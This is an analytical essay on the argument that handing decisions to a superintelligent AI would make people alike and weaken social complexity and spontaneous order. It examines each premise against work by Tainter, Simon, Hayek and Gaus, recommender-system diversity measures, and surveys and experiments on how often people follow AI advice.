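# Whether handing decisions to AI makes people alike and society less complex

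## The argument and its terms

The homogenisation argument concerns a society in which nearly everyone follows the advice of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers argue that if people leave their decisions to such a system, they will come to behave alike and live in surroundings that look alike, and society will lose the variety that lets it adapt. The argument assumes that the AI does what people ask and gives good advice, whereas most writing about the dangers of AI deals with systems that malfunction or pursue goals of their own.

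Versions of this worry are older than chatbots. Since the 2000s, researchers have argued over whether recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs and products on websites, help people find unusual things or send everybody to the same hits. That dispute supplied a distinction that is essential to this argument, between the variety in one person's life and the variety across a population.

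### The five premises

1. People will leave more and more of their decisions to a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence will steer different people towards similar behaviour.
3. Goods, buildings and places will grow similar too, because they follow what people choose.
4. This sameness weakens social complexity (roughly, the number of different roles, groups and institutions in a society and the density of the ties between them) and dynamic order (social order that arises and keeps changing through many people's separate adjustments, with nobody directing the whole).
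5. The weakening is a loss, and the gains from better decisions do not outweigh it.

Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts, premise 4 is a social theory that researchers could test on societies without AI, and premise 5 is a value judgement. A critic can accept the premises up to any point and reject the next. One might grant that everybody will consult AI but deny that it would tell them all the same thing, since a system that knows its users well can fit its advice to each of them (personalisation). Another might accept premises 1 to 4 but think that cured diseases and fewer ruined marriages outweigh the loss. The argument depends on premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, but it could probably do without premise 3, because people who act alike might weaken their institutions even in a town with varied buildings.

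### Who has argued for what

Nobody appears to have defended all five premises together. Different writers accept different premises, often for largely unrelated reasons.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama make the boldest forecast of sameness in *The Age of Superintelligence*. They assume that superintelligence arrives safely and stays under control, but they still expect "global standardization". In their unusual account, once AI can do every job better and more cheaply than a person, human labour loses its economic value and power passes to whoever owns the superintelligence. The owners cannot tolerate a rival, so they limit everyone else's technology, censor what people read, and set the values of the whole society, which leaves the world under one system of rules.

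This is standardisation by command, and it would happen even if no ordinary person ever asked the machine for advice. It also concerns rules more than what people eat or build. But Ishizaki and Sugiyama also think that people without superintelligence might live inside simulations and create the world they desire there, which could make their lives very different from one another. They accept that the work may resemble a speculative position paper. Their most important step is the claim that owners will not share, and they support it with little besides the fierce race to build the technology. So they support the conclusion that the world will become more alike, but hardly any of premises 1 and 2.

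A 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong gets closer to the idea of shared advice. It compares millions of people consulting the same few chatbots with the Apple series *Pluribus*, in which most of humanity joins a single collective mind whose members are calm and kind and all know the same things. The essay also suggests a mechanism for premise 2. When two people disagree, each has reason to move some way towards the other's position, but a user can hardly change the model's position, so all users move towards it. The essay also notes that specialisation becomes meaningless in the series because everyone can do everything, which is a version of premise 4. It adds that people who take advice from a system built around one moral aim inherit that aim without choosing it, which bears on premise 5.

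The comparison is weak in one obvious way: the characters in *Pluribus* share memories and a will, while two people who ask the same chatbot share a source of advice that either can ignore. The writers concede much of this. They say they are not predicting a collective consciousness, and they hope for AI that improves people's thinking without making everyone think alike. They are also writing about present chatbots.

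Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) come nearest to the core of the argument in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They think people are beginning to use language models, the programs behind chatbots, in place of their own deliberation. If many people consult the same system or similar ones, and those systems have consistent leanings, then their decisions will be correlated in ways that do not reflect how much their preferences vary. They hold that a population needs variety in its decisions to solve problems and correct mistakes. They add that later models will learn from the behaviour of people whom earlier models influenced, so eventually there may be no human behaviour left to learn from that models haven't influenced.

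That covers premises 1, 2 and 4 for today's technology, though Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno hedge all of it. Most of the studies they cite measure what people say they do or intend to do, and few observe anyone relying on AI for a decision that matters. They say that homogenisation is not inevitable and depends on factors such as how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how well the advice fits the individual. They take no position on premise 5. AI advice can reach people who could never afford a lawyer, and in some settings it might make a population more varied.

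Other works address individual premises. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an extreme version of premise 1, in which people are "happy slaves" who let an AI far smarter than today's choose their dinner, vote, partner and job. It focuses on lost autonomy and says little about sameness. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) bears on premises 4 and 5. It argues that stable coordination requires people to be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, and that an AI which imposes outcomes bypasses those procedures even when it is right. The paper treats this requirement as a limit on acceptable solutions that cannot be traded for efficiency. Anyone who accepts that limit does not need premise 5's claim that the losses outweigh the gains. However, the paper is about AI that imposes its answers, while the homogenisation argument mostly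 concerns people who ask AI for answers.

Premise 3 has the fewest defenders. Its closest support comes from *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026), which simulates residents of four American metropolitan areas choosing where to eat with the help of a recommender that retrains every week on the visits it has influenced. At least a fifth of the venues lost all their simulated customers, whichever algorithm the researchers used. This gives premise 3 only preliminary support, because the surviving restaurants may still differ from each other.

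### Superintelligence, optimisers and delegation

Ishizaki and Sugiyama give a formal definition of superintelligence. Write Γ for any cognitive test, Γ_M for the score of an AI model M on that test, and Γ_H for the human score. Superintelligence exists when

∀Γ ∃M : Γ_M ≥ Γ_H

Under this definition, for every test there is some model that does at least as well as people. It can be a different model for each test, and it need not exist yet, provided that an AI could build it in a finite time. This definition is broader than the everyday one, since it covers every test rather than nearly all, but it requires less of a margin, since a tie is enough. The everyday sense is enough for the homogenisation argument, which needs an AI so much better than its users that following it is usually sensible.

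An optimiser is a system that picks whichever action scores highest on some objective. A route planner does this without being superintelligent, and a superintelligence could instead lay out the considerations on each side and leave the ranking to the user. The argument is about a system that is both, a superintelligence that people consult and that looks for the single best answer. That answer can depend on the user, so an optimiser can send two people to different places. In the simulated recommenders of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), for example, the program scores every item for each user at each moment and shows that user the twenty items with the highest scores. Premise 2 is the claim that an optimiser would not send people to different places often enough to keep them different.

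Delegation means letting an AI settle a choice, and it comes in degrees. The mildest is following advice, as when someone who can't decide between two flats asks an AI and rents the one it recommends. Accepting a default goes further, because the AI's choice stands unless somebody objects. For example, a grocery app fills the weekly basket and the shopper pays without changing anything. Giving the AI authority to act goes further still, as when it books a family's holiday, pays for it and then tells them the dates.

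Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno count a decision as delegated when it has some consequence and people adopt an AI's recommendation with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought of their own. Someone who asks an AI which streets flood in winter, and then weighs the answer with everything else, has still made the choice and so has not delegated it. They suggest testing for delegation by looking at whether people go along with the AI when it contradicts their own earlier view or an expert's.

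People have long handed decisions to those who know more, as patients do with surgeons. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as fundamental to how a society organises itself, because it lets people reach goals beyond their own abilities. A defender of premise 1 therefore needs to assume only an adviser who is better at almost everything, not a great change in human nature. But patients go to many different surgeons, and the number of advisers matters a good deal to premise 2.

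### Measuring sameness

Homogenisation is a fall in population diversity, which is how much people differ from one another in what they do, own or believe. Within-person diversity is how varied one person's choices are. One can rise while the other falls, and much confusion comes from inferring one from the other.

A convenient measure for both is the effective number of options. Take the share of choices that goes to each option, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

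N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If ten restaurants each get a tenth of the visits, the squared shares add up to 0.1 and N is 10. If one restaurant gets 91 per cent and the other nine get 1 per cent each, N is about 1.2, which matches the common-sense view that the town has, in effect, one restaurant. The sum of squares is the chance that two visits picked at random were to the same restaurant. Political scientists use the formula for N to count parties, and ecologists use a version of it to count species.

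Suppose a hundred people are split evenly among ten restaurants, and each person always goes to the same one. Each person's effective number is 1, and the town's is 10. A recommender then has each person rotate evenly among three restaurants, all chosen from the same four, with equal numbers of visits to each of the four. (There are four ways to choose three from four, so assigning 25 people to each achieves this.) Each person's effective number rises to 3 and the town's falls to 4, so the diners have become more alike even though each one's choices are more varied.

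The town's score doesn't show whether diners differ from one another. Suppose that everyone instead rotates evenly among all ten restaurants. The town still scores 10, as at the start, but all hundred diners now have the same dining habits. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare a whole landscape with the sites inside it, and they deal with it by dividing the landscape's figure by the local one. The same method works for diners if the town's score is divided by the individual diner's.

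| | Within-person | Population | Population ÷ within-person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps to one of ten | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Each rotates among three of the same four | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Everyone rotates among all ten | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The last column is roughly the number of kinds of diner. When it reaches 1, there is only one kind, however many restaurants stay open. A fall in the population figure shows that the range of things people do has shrunk. The ratio shows when the differences between people have disappeared even though that range remains.

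Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, were early to show that recommenders can make each person's purchases more diverse while reducing diversity across all customers. The recommenders they studied suggest what similar customers bought, so they cannot suggest a product that has hardly sold, even to someone who would like it. As a result, customers hear about products that are new to them, but they tend to hear about the same ones.

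They use a model of two products, white and black, to show how such a lead builds up. The system always recommends whichever product has sold more. A customer accepts the recommendation with probability r, and otherwise picks white with probability p. When white is ahead, the chance of a white purchase is therefore p(1 − r) + r. If p is one half and r is 0.3, that chance is 65 per cent, even though customers like the two products equally. If black had pulled ahead by luck, it would be 35 per cent.

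The reverse pattern also occurs. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised experiment on the streaming service Spotify, in which some users got podcast suggestions based on their own music listening and others got podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personal suggestions made the average user's podcast listening 11.51 per cent less diverse but the whole group's listening 5.96 per cent more diverse, because people went deeper into different niches. The result might have been different if the comparison group had received no suggestions at all.

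Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure diversity. Many researchers use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over the items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each person's Gini only over the items that person has already consumed. A diner who always eats at one restaurant and a diner who rotates evenly among three therefore both score 0, so the measure misses the improvement from one restaurant to three. Their finding that individual diversity falls over two simulated years means that each person's consumption becomes more uneven, which can happen even if people try more things. The fall also appears at every rate of accepting recommendations they simulated, including zero, so it is hard to attribute to the recommendations alone.

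They measure likeness between people more directly by dividing the number of items two people have both consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. In the restaurant example, the average over all pairs rises from 0.09 to 0.62.

Deciding what counts as one option takes judgment. Barlacchi and colleagues' shopping data lists items such as "coffee", so two people who buy very different beans would look the same. The four surviving restaurants, if their menus are long, might offer more dishes than the original ten did, so variety could rise even though there are fewer restaurants. Any claim that people are becoming alike depends on which options are listed, so it helps to know who chose them.

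### What homogenisation is not

Polarisation is the sorting of people into camps that differ sharply or rarely meet. It can happen without homogenisation. If rich and poor diners stop sharing restaurants, but the ten restaurants keep equal trade, the town's effective number is still 10. The two can also happen together. Weng and colleagues gave each simulated resident the income band of their home neighbourhood, and measured how unevenly people's time at food venues was spread over the four bands. With the most accurate algorithm, people were 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than in reality, and in the same simulations a fifth or more of the venues emptied. Ishizaki and Sugiyama predict a similar pairing worldwide, with a single system of rules and an unbridgeable gap between two classes. So evidence that a society is polarising does not refute premise 2, because people may be growing alike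 within each camp or drawing on a shorter list of options overall.

People can agree on facts and still live differently. Two people can believe the same forecast of rain, yet one stays in and the other goes for a walk. Drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road but can disagree about most other things. A superintelligence that ended every factual dispute would therefore not settle how people live, unless we assume that sufficiently informed and rational people would also come to agree on values. Value pluralists reject this assumption, called rational convergence, because they hold that there are several basic goods and no single scale for ranking them.

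Freedom is also different from variety, though writers on AI often treat them as the same. If an official assigned every citizen a different trade, there would be plenty of variety but no freedom. People can also be alike and free, as when a hundred people have tried every restaurant and all prefer the same one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger point where people permanently lose the ability to change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have handed over. By that standard, people could delegate a great deal and become very similar but remain free, as long as they could still end the arrangement.

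Whether people are forced is a poor guide to their autonomy, however. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) concludes that AI can influence behaviour without coercing people, changing their incentives or even recommending anything, through the authority that people attribute to its predictions. People experience the resulting decisions as their own. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list the erosion of autonomy as a risk separate from homogenisation, and they seem right to, because the complaint in *When Autonomy Breaks* would apply just as strongly if the machine picked a different dinner, spouse and job for every person.

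## What social complexity and dynamic order mean

Premise 4 claims that sameness weakens social complexity and dynamic order. Researchers define complexity in quite different ways, and the premise is plausible under some definitions but untenable under others. The anthropologist Tainter (2006) recalls in *Introducing Social and Cultural Complexity* that he wrote with an ecologist for five years before finding that they meant different things by the word.

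### Parts inside parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon considered whether physical, biological and social systems have anything interesting in common, and gave one of the most general definitions of a complex system. It is, roughly, a system with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". Someone who knew all the parts and the laws of their interaction would still find it hard to work out what the whole will do.

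Simon thought that complexity often takes the form of hierarchy, meaning parts inside parts, with or without bosses. A country, for example, contains towns, which contain firms and households. The parts are also partly independent. Augier and Simon (2000) call a system "nearly decomposable" when interaction within each part is much denser and faster than interaction between parts. In a hospital, the nurses on one ward talk to each other all day and to the laundry staff perhaps once, so a quarrel on the ward barely affects the laundry.

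Simon hoped that the ties that cut across the hierarchy would matter little. Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) doubts this, because in many systems a small difference in one place can lead to a large difference elsewhere. Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, has a similar doubt, but he agrees with Simon that complex systems need structure and adds that chaos in itself does not lead to complexity. A riot, for example, is disorderly and hard to predict, but it is not complex in Simon's sense because it has few lasting parts and no levels.

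This definition doesn't require the parts to differ from each other. People with the same habits could live in separate households, firms and towns, and their society would still be complex. Degradation would mean losing levels or the partial independence of the parts. That might happen if households stopped asking their neighbours, doctors and priests for advice and all asked one AI, because a change in the AI would then reach every household on the same day. The problem would arise even if the AI gave each household different advice, so it depends more on the number of advisers than on how alike people become.

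### Different roles, held together

For Tainter, a society is complex when it has many different roles and institutions, and enough organisation to make them work together. He reports that hunter-gatherer societies may have no more than a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

Tainter uses a military landing to show that variety alone doesn't make a system complex. In 1942 American forces shipped about 500,000 types of object to Casablanca. They should have stowed whatever they needed first on top, but loaded the ships haphazardly. Guns reached the beach without gunsights, ammunition or gunners. Somebody had used important radio equipment as ballast because it was heavy, and the medical supplies stayed on board for 36 critical hours. Tainter calls such a system complicated but not complex. Stowing the same objects in the right order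 would have made the cargo far better organised without making it more diverse.

Organisation works by constraining people. In small societies most people could do most tasks, whereas a specialist does a few tasks in a predictable way, and Tainter concludes that complexity simplifies the behaviour of individuals. Narrow, predictable lives can therefore be part of a more complex society, since specialisation makes each person's work less varied but the population more diverse. Constraint can also come from equals as well as from above. The member states of the European Union are in principle unranked, but they constrain one another through common policy.

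Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, argues that societies become more complex to solve problems, usually by adding specialists, offices, rules or technology. Each addition takes energy, labour, money or time. People tend to use the least demanding solutions first, so later ones bring less return for the effort. Between 1850 and 1910, for example, American dairy farmers raised the yield of each cow by 50 per cent with better feed and sanitation and winter milking, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. Tainter thinks people dislike complexity but accept it because it mostly works.

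If that's right, a superintelligence could reduce social complexity without making people more alike. If it solved problems using fewer resources than new offices and specialists do, people would stop adding them. Under Premise 4, sameness causes the damage, so its defenders need to separate the effect of sameness from the effect of having a very good problem solver.

Degradation in Tainter's sense is the loss of roles, institutions or the organisation between them. He calls it collapse when a society shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (his 1988 book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). He calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline. Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021) reproduces his list of signs of collapse, which includes less specialisation, less trade and less information passing between people, but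 also less central control and less regimentation of behaviour. A society that followed one adviser might lose specialists and become more regimented at the same time, which would match one sign on the list and contradict another.

### Complexity and size

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity…*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tried to measure social complexity across history. They used Seshat, a database of past societies that they built with historians and archaeologists. It covered 414 societies from 30 places around the world. They coded these societies at hundred-year intervals, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE.

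They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics. Three of these are the society's population, its territory and the population of its largest city. The others are its levels of hierarchy, its government posts and courts, its infrastructure, its writing and record-keeping, its kinds of literature and its money. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for the single score on which the societies differ most:

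C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Here each z is a society's value on one characteristic, and the weights w are those that make C vary as much as possible when their squares add up to 1. If the nine characteristics were on a common scale and unrelated to each other, C would capture about a ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent. Turchin and colleagues found that C captured 77.2 per cent and that all nine characteristics contributed about equally.

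They had expected two scores, one for size and hierarchy and another for features such as specialised roles. They also checked whether the pattern held worldwide by leaving out one region at a time and predicting its societies from the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median result ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The pattern is strong overall, but it tended to be weakest in regions with few societies to predict.

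The finding means that large societies of the past were usually complex too, but size and complexity are still different things. If a kingdom doubled its population by adding copies of the same farming village, it would gain no new roles and hardly any new institutions.

Seshat's measures would also miss most of what the homogenisation argument is about. None of the nine characteristics records how much ordinary people differ in habits, beliefs or possessions. Several of the government variables record only whether a post exists, so a country with one professional judge scores the same on that variable as a country with ten thousand. People could become very alike while their society kept its cities, courts, roads and currency, and its score would barely change. By this measure, a society degrades when it shrinks or loses something like writing or a layer of administration.

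### Order that nobody directs

Dynamic order comes from a different tradition and is close to what the economist Friedrich Hayek called spontaneous order, in which people make separate decisions under shared rules. He used the term "great society" for a large society of this kind, where strangers cooperate under impersonal rules. Cowen, reviewing a book by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, notes that these rules constrain what people do without determining it. For example, property law stops a farmer from taking a neighbour's field but lets the farmer choose what to plant.

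Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, describes the process as a set of loops. Alf's decision affects Betty's, Betty's affects Charlie's, and Charlie's affects Alf's. When many people want different things, the result quickly becomes impossible to calculate. diZerega (2014) contrasts this mutual response, which occurs in living things and societies, with the simple collisions of billiard balls.

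Spontaneous order can produce sameness by itself. In Gaus's example, some fifteenth-century clocks ran anticlockwise, including one in a Florence cathedral. As more people used the clockwise kind, everyone else had more reason to use it too, and it took over without anyone imposing it. Dynamic order and diversity can therefore exist without each other, since a planner could also impose variety.

On this view, a society degrades when people stop adjusting to one another, which could happen if they follow a superintelligence's advice. Suppose Alf and Betty both want to open a bakery on the same street, and the AI steers Betty to another town before either has rented a shop. The result may be better for both, but neither has adjusted to the other, because the AI coordinated their plans. Still, it's not obvious that following the AI would count as degradation, since people are free to ignore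 its advice and the order is arguably still spontaneous. Separately, Hayek and Gaus doubted that any central authority could coordinate people's plans well.

### How diversity breeds diversity

Gaus's account explains why dynamic order might depend on people being different. As Cowen summarises it, each person's experiment in living changes everyone else's surroundings, prompting further experiments. Gaus thought ways of life multiply this way, much as products and occupations do in a large market. As people specialise, they also come to rely on more strangers, so the ties between them grow along with the variety.

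The idea has a parallel in biology. *Niche emergence as an autocatalytic process in the evolution of ecosystems* (2018) argues that new species create niches for further species, and that this drives ecological diversity more than dividing up existing niches does. The process is called autocatalytic because its products help produce more of the same.

The car shows how such a chain works in an economy:

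1. Cars become common, and drivers need fuel away from home, so some people open filling stations.
2. Drivers also want better surfaces, and paved roads make long journeys practical.
3. Travellers on long journeys need somewhere to sleep and park, which creates an opening for the motel.
4. People on the road want quick meals, so fast-food restaurants open too, and they need suppliers of their own.
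5. Good roads let people live far from their work. Suburbs grow, and the people who move there need cars, which brings the chain back to its start.

A chain like this closes some niches while it opens others. Blacksmiths and buggy makers, for example, lost most of their trade. The order of the steps also matters. Scientific American's *The Evolving Web of Future Wealth* points out that a firm that invented the television remote control in 1910 would have had no use for it, because there were no televisions.

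On Gaus's account, we should watch how fast new niches open and people fill them. Suppose that for every hundred occupations, people start three new ones each year while two old ones die out. The number of occupations grows by 1 per cent a year and doubles in about 70 years. If people start only two, the growth stops, even though the society has as many occupations as before. Degradation in this sense could begin while a society still looked as varied as ever. It could also spread, because some niches depend on others, as motels depend on drivers. *Niche emergence as an autocatalytic process in the evolution of ecosystems* predicts that extinctions in ecosystems will follow a power law, with many small extinctions and a few very large ones.

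*The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus 2018) divides a moral outlook into six elements: a person's standards, their way of revising those standards, the categories into which they sort the world, the options they consider, their predictions of where each option would lead, and their way of turning all this into a ranking. If there are ten reasonable positions on each element, and any combination is reasonable, there are a million possible outlooks. Complete agreement on standards would still leave 100,000. By the same arithmetic, an AI that supplied everyone's categories, options and predictions would leave only a thousand, even if it changed nobody's values. The numbers are only illustrative, and real elements surely influence each other, but shared advice on facts could remove a great deal of variety.

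Gaus adds that a society needs views that are far apart to be diverse, however many small differences it has. The effective number of options doesn't measure this distance, so two nearly identical ways of life count as much as two very different ones. A town with fifty slightly different coffee shops might score well but give its residents few new ideas.

Gaus would probably have rejected premise 4. At the end of his last book, in a passage quoted in the Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive*, he writes that "only great and sustained coercion can truly put the brake on" the open society's growing diversity. He thought that when someone blocks one avenue, new niches appear elsewhere. But he was thinking of opponents who try to suppress diversity while other people keep looking for openings. Good advice might reduce the number of people who look. Someone who would have opened the first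 motel in the county might learn from the AI that most such ventures fail, and take a job at the bank. The niche would then stay empty even though nobody had blocked it. But the AI might also find a promising niche that no person had seen and suggest it to someone, in which case delegation would speed up the growth of diversity.

### Three hard cases

An army whose soldiers all had the same training, clothes, meals and opinions could still have many ranks. With 100,000 privates and one commander for every ten people at each level up to a single general, it would have six. But nine in ten soldiers would be privates, so the effective number of ranks would be only about 1.2. Simon would still call the army complex, because it has units inside units. Seshat's coders would record its professional soldiers, officers and levels of command. Tainter would find a great deal of organisation and little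 differentiation. Hayek would find no spontaneous order, because the plan comes from the general.

So people can be very alike and still form a complex organisation, at least in Simon's sense. But the army is limited in what it can do while its soldiers stay identical. To run a field hospital, for example, it has to train some of them as surgeons, which makes them different from the rest.

The next case is a world where everyone owns the same phone, made by thousands of kinds of specialist. The effective number of phones is 1, but miners, chemists, chip designers, patent lawyers and ships' crews all work in the supply chain. By Tainter's definition, this society is very complex. The case suggests that premise 3 could come true without giving premise 4 much support, because goods can be uniform while work is varied. A uniform product can even create niches, since someone who writes software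 for the phone can sell it to the whole world. Some variety does disappear, such as the rival teams who would have designed other phones, but the phone would threaten social complexity only if people's working lives became uniform too.

The hardest case is a society whose people live simple, similar lives that depend on very intricate machines. They keep the same hours and eat much the same food, while millions of specialised programs run the farms, power stations and courts and bargain with one another over resources. Already, most people who turn on a tap know almost nothing about the water system, and Tainter would say that complexity has simplified their behaviour. But other people run today's waterworks, whereas in the imagined society programs have taken over that job and nearly all the others.

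A society that hands decisions to AI might have only a few dozen human roles, like the hunter-gatherers in Tainter's comparison, and still be the most complex society that has ever existed if we count people and machines together. Complexity could therefore move from people to AI without lowering the total, so a defender of premise 4 has to say whose complexity matters.

Whether to count machines as part of a society's complexity depends on why one cares about complexity. Someone who fears that society will fail to cope with new problems should count them, because a program that can redesign a power grid is as useful in an emergency as an engineer who can. To show that a society is fragile, one would then have to show that its machines would fail too, not just that its people live simple lives. Someone who cares about what people can do for themselves, or how they depend on each other, has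 good reason to count only human roles and the ties between them.

Counting only people raises a different problem. If they hand over their jobs along with their decisions, the number of human roles falls immediately, so premise 4 looks true whether or not people become alike. The premise is interesting only if human roles and ties decline because people have come to make similar choices.

### The strongest version of premise 4

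Tainter notes that some ecologists treat complexity and diversity as the same thing. If they are right, premise 4 is trivially true, because making people more alike would reduce complexity by definition. If complexity means the characteristics that Turchin and colleagues measured, or the combined structure of people and machines, the premise is probably false, because either could stay the same or grow while people became more alike. If complexity is meant in Simon's sense, the premise rests on a confusion between people being alike and people sharing an adviser.

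The premise is strongest when it concerns human roles and ties, and the process by which people's separate experiments create new ones. On that reading, people who make the same choices will try fewer new things, so fewer niches will open, and human society will end up with fewer roles and weaker ties than it would otherwise have had.

This version could be true or false. Its weak point is that very few people are needed to open a niche. One person can start the first motel, and thousands of similar people can then copy it or work in it. People could become much more alike on average and society could still produce many new niches, if a small minority kept experimenting. Defenders of this version therefore need to show that unusual people would also become more like everyone else.

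## Why people would hand decisions to an AI, and how far

Premise 1 is a forecast that people will leave more and more of their decisions to a superintelligence. The argument works only if unusual people do this too, because a few experimenters could keep a society varied even if everyone else took the superintelligence's advice.

### How delegation could spread

Nobody has to plan or force the change. It could happen through ordinary competition:

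1. The AI's advice is better on average than people's own judgement.
2. People who follow it do better than people who don't.
3. Their competitors have to follow it too, or they lose customers, jobs and investors.
4. People who decide less for themselves get worse at it, and fewer of them learn how.
5. Refusing the advice becomes costly, because anyone who refuses has weaker skills and stronger rivals than before.

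A superintelligence would give people better advice almost by definition, and this is partly true of today's AI. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes an unpublished study in which researchers collected questions about money from 1,000 adults and simulated what would happen if they followed an AI's answers for life. In the simulation, they ended up with more savings, but the researchers thought the AI recommended spending cuts that were too harsh for people who lost their jobs.

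*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any system trying to seize power. Firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind rivals that let AI choose their suppliers and investments. Training an expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few equivalents when they use AI.

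On this account, institutions have served people fairly well partly because they need people. A state has much less reason to keep its citizens represented when its revenue comes from taxing AI profits instead of their work. Culture also changes as AI competes with human artists and companions. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but firms that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't.

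This argument is stronger for firms than for private life. Haulage companies competing for the same contracts can't ignore an AI that plans better routes, but someone who chooses bad holidays loses nothing to the neighbours. Competition affects private choices mainly when people want the same scarce thing, such as a job or a flat. Kulveit and colleagues also mostly describe AI that replaces people's work, which could happen even if everyone still made their private choices without AI.

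Kulveit and colleagues add that skill may decline before AI takes over a task, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to handle tax advice may never train as a tax adviser. Clients would then find fewer human advisers and turn to AI, even if its advice was no better. This is plausible, but they reason from incentives and don't measure anyone's skills. A good AI adviser can also teach, so some people might end up making better decisions on their own than before.

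### How many people ask

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say the evidence that people actually delegate decisions to AI is uneven. The evidence that people consult it is much firmer, at least on health. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found that 29 per cent of US adults use AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

Most of these people have not replaced their doctors. West Health (2026) reports that more than half of recent users asked AI about a health question before or after seeing a doctor. PBS describes a Pew Research Center survey which found that about 85 per cent of adults get health information at least sometimes from health care providers, and about 20 per cent from chatbots. Among people who use AI for health, 19 per cent told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and they might well go back to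 human advice if they could afford it.

Estimates of how many people use AI for help with money vary more widely. WLRN cites a survey of 4,000 people by the data company J.D. Power, in which 40 per cent had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of its online American sample had used AI for financial advice or information, also over three months. But in Gallup's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports that only one in five people who sought financial guidance used AI, and that few trusted what it told them. Online samples probably include more people who are comfortable with technology.

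The evidence on law and personal matters is thinner. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by a price comparison company, found that 39 per cent of Britons would definitely or maybe use AI instead of a solicitor for a legal question. That figure measures willingness rather than use, and it includes people who were unsure. The survey also found that 43 per cent had asked a chatbot about something personal, and that 18 per cent had acted on its personal advice without a second opinion. The last figure comes closest to measuring delegation, because these people acted on the advice without checking it.

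Even frequent chatbot users ask for personal advice less often than for other things. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 87 per cent used chatbots at least a few times a week, but only 45 per cent asked about personal decisions that often, and 12 per cent never did.

### How many do what it says

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, which suggests that some people were trying an easy suggestion or giving an agreeable answer. People also reported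 following high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time.

However, discussing a problem with the AI brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. This counts against the claim that people who follow AI advice do better and others copy them. In private life, it may also be hard to see who is doing better.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, observed choices directly. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, one cautious and one aggressive, and could revise their choice. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a line where 0 is the cautious recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one, and calculated:

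pass-through = average position of those shown the aggressive advice − average position of those shown the cautious advice

On a scale from 0, if everybody ignored the advice, to 1, if everybody obeyed it, the result was about 0.37. About 81 per cent of participants changed their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the advice, but they typically moved only about half way to it.

Moving only half way toward an AI's advice could still make people alike if they all received the same advice. Suppose someone would have chosen x, the AI recommends a, and the person moves a fraction λ of the way from x to a. They end up at x + λ(a − x), so the gap between any two people shrinks to 1 − λ of its original size. If λ is one half, one round of advice halves the gap and three rounds leave an eighth of it, provided that people don't drift back toward their old views between rounds.

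People can also trust an adviser without acting any differently. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who first chatted with an AI rated it far more rational and trustworthy than others rated their human advisers. Yet they gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

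The AI seldom gave participants much direction. It affirmed what they were doing in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When it named a sum, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 in all 20 attempts. An AI that adapts its advice to each user in this way isn't really making the decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people go along with an AI that contradicts them.

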